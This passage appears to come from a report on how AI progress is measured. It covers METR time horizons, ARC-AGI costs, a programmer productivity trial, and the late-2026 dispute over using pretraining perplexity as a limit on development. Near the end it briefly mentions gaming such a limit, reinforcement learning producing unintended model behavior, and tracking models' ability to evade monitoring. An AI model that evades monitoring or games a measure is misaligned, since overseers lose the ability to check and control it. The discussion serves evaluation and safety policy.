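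In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecasts much too conservative. By then, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

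That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports for the original plot. The model had nearly saturated METR's tasks, few of which were very long, and METR had only guessed how long people would take on many of the long ones. According to an Anthropic text that 53AI reprints, METR could later say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

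The old tasks were therefore no longer enough by spring 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update METR released in November, includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on the judgment tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

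Adding longer tasks is expensive. Having five experts each complete a 160-hour task takes 800 hours of work, or 20 working weeks, for one data point. Tasks without clear answers also require paying expert judges, who may disagree.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Increasing the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold again to 5 hours, so a steady doubling time does not have to mean steady progress.

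METR's human times are also uncertain, because they usually come from the people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is more reliable than its horizon for any one model. Even the trend could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested.

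### Cost at a fixed score

Models with nearly perfect scores can still differ in cost. On ARC-AGI-1, a score of about 90 percent became roughly 390 times cheaper in the year after o3's larger run. Vahdati and colleagues found that the cost per puzzle varied by five orders of magnitude among the systems they surveyed.

A comparison with people is harder, because it depends on what counts as the human cost. GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort cost about 25 times as much per ARC-AGI-3 game as ARC Prize paid its human testers. ARC Prize points out that most of the testers' pay was for their time and willingness to take part. If the human cost is instead the price of electricity equal to the energy the brain uses, it is less than a tenth of a cent per game, and Astra is about 470,000 times as expensive. The 25-fold figure is fairer, since Astra's price also covers much more than electricity.

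Companies also set prices for business reasons, and ARC Prize's changing estimates for o3 show how much prices can affect a result. Computation is a steadier measure, but companies rarely disclose it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports one exception, that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. People who had estimated the company's progress from its supposed spending would have underestimated how much better methods contributed.

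### Results outside the test

Solving an open problem, as Claude and Levent Alpöge did when they proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, rules out a memorized answer. But such successes are hard to turn into a rate of progress, because failed attempts get much less attention. A list of problems fixed in advance, such as Epoch AI's set of open mathematics problems, deals with this. Dividing the credit is still difficult when a person and a model work together.

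Productivity is closer to what most people want from AI, but measuring it requires careful experiments. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The programmers' misjudgment is still a reason not to rely on users' own estimates.

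Some of the most important results are private. AI companies have the best evidence of how much AI speeds up AI development, and they have strong commercial reasons to withhold it. In a text reprinted by 53AI, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show the size of this speedup and that evidence from inside the companies is needed. METR studied the question at Anthropic and suggested in November 2026 that AI might have doubled the pace of progress there, but Newsroom America describes the published study as heavily redacted.

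### The dispute over perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress without tasks, using perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

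The model reads a text that was not in its training data and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −log *p* over all tokens.

Researchers also call this the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Using natural logarithms, the model's log-perplexity is about 1.04. Its perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so its average uncertainty was the same as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

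OpenAI's values were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A small change in the average may reflect a large improvement on the difficult parts of a text, because much of the text is easy to predict.

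*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the 13 models OpenAI had disclosed. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI had measured log-perplexity on its own code, and Toby Ord worried that recent models did better partly because their training included more code. Ivanov's results make this less likely to matter much, because perplexity on code was closely related to perplexity on web pages and other text among openly available models.

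Pachocki wanted to use the measure to control the pace of AI development as well as track it. Each company would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the data but noted that perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Perplexity had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also quoted Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

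Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main evidence combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as Faisal reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
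|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points although their losses are almost the same. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The capability scores come from a competitor of OpenAI, but Epoch AI's public index gives o1 and o3 very similar scores, 142.7 and 147.1. Kaplan concluded that a low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but that a high loss does not show that it lacks ability. Perplexity therefore cannot support a necessity claim.

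According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argued that companies could evade a limit by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as any other. Finally, Kaplan objected that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic had evidence that flawed training exercises of this kind had contributed to some recent incidents.

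Ivanov estimated how much a cap could slow progress. Using 19 open models, he found that ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year even when perplexity stayed the same, about 52 percent of the overall rate for the leading open models. A cap would therefore at most halve the rate of progress, though the remaining rate could plausibly be 35 to 75 percent of the original. The effect could be smaller because companies under a cap would probably invest more in other methods. Ivanov was also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

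Kaplan proposed tracking loss together with a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wanted outside auditors to check the companies' internal numbers. This is a better plan for a safety limit because it measures the dangerous abilities more directly, though parts of it are hard to measure. Perplexity is still useful for tracking progress within one company because it has no pass mark and can keep falling after models saturate ordinary exams. But companies use different data and units, so even Kaplan compares only the shapes of their curves.

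### What to publish in advance

A benchmark's author should state exactly what a pass would show before anyone passes. The author should say whether passing is sufficient for intelligence, necessary for it, or only a sign of progress, and which definition of intelligence is being used. Aguilera Briones notes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. ARC-AGI-1's 85 percent target had this problem because the human average behind it came from easier puzzles.

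The author should also list the other ways a system could pass and a check for each. If practice on the format is one of them, the author can keep a second version with different symbols and announce how large a drop in score would count against the claim. Such a check is much harder to dismiss as an excuse if it was planned from the start.

Many disputes over o3 and GPT-6 Astra were about test conditions. Benchmark designers can prevent some of these by specifying the harness, number of attempts, tools, spending limit and allowed training on published tasks. They should also publish the margin of error. If the conditions have to change later, they can report results under both the old and new ones, as ARC Prize now does with its harnesses.

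Authors will find it hardest to write down which results would change their minds. The list should include results that would weaken the claim even if systems keep passing, and it should name who will judge them. Aguilera Briones recommends examining who sets, certifies and can revise a definition of AGI, and whether they profit from a particular verdict.

For example, an author introducing a new set of games could claim that a system can learn simple rules as well as people do if it matches the median tester on 50 hidden games for no more than $20 per game. The author could promise to withdraw the claim if the system's score fell by more than ten points when the colors and controls changed. If the author also claimed that the games predict learning at work, they could plan to give passing systems an hour with unfamiliar accounting software, and to drop this second claim if most of them failed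 to learn it.
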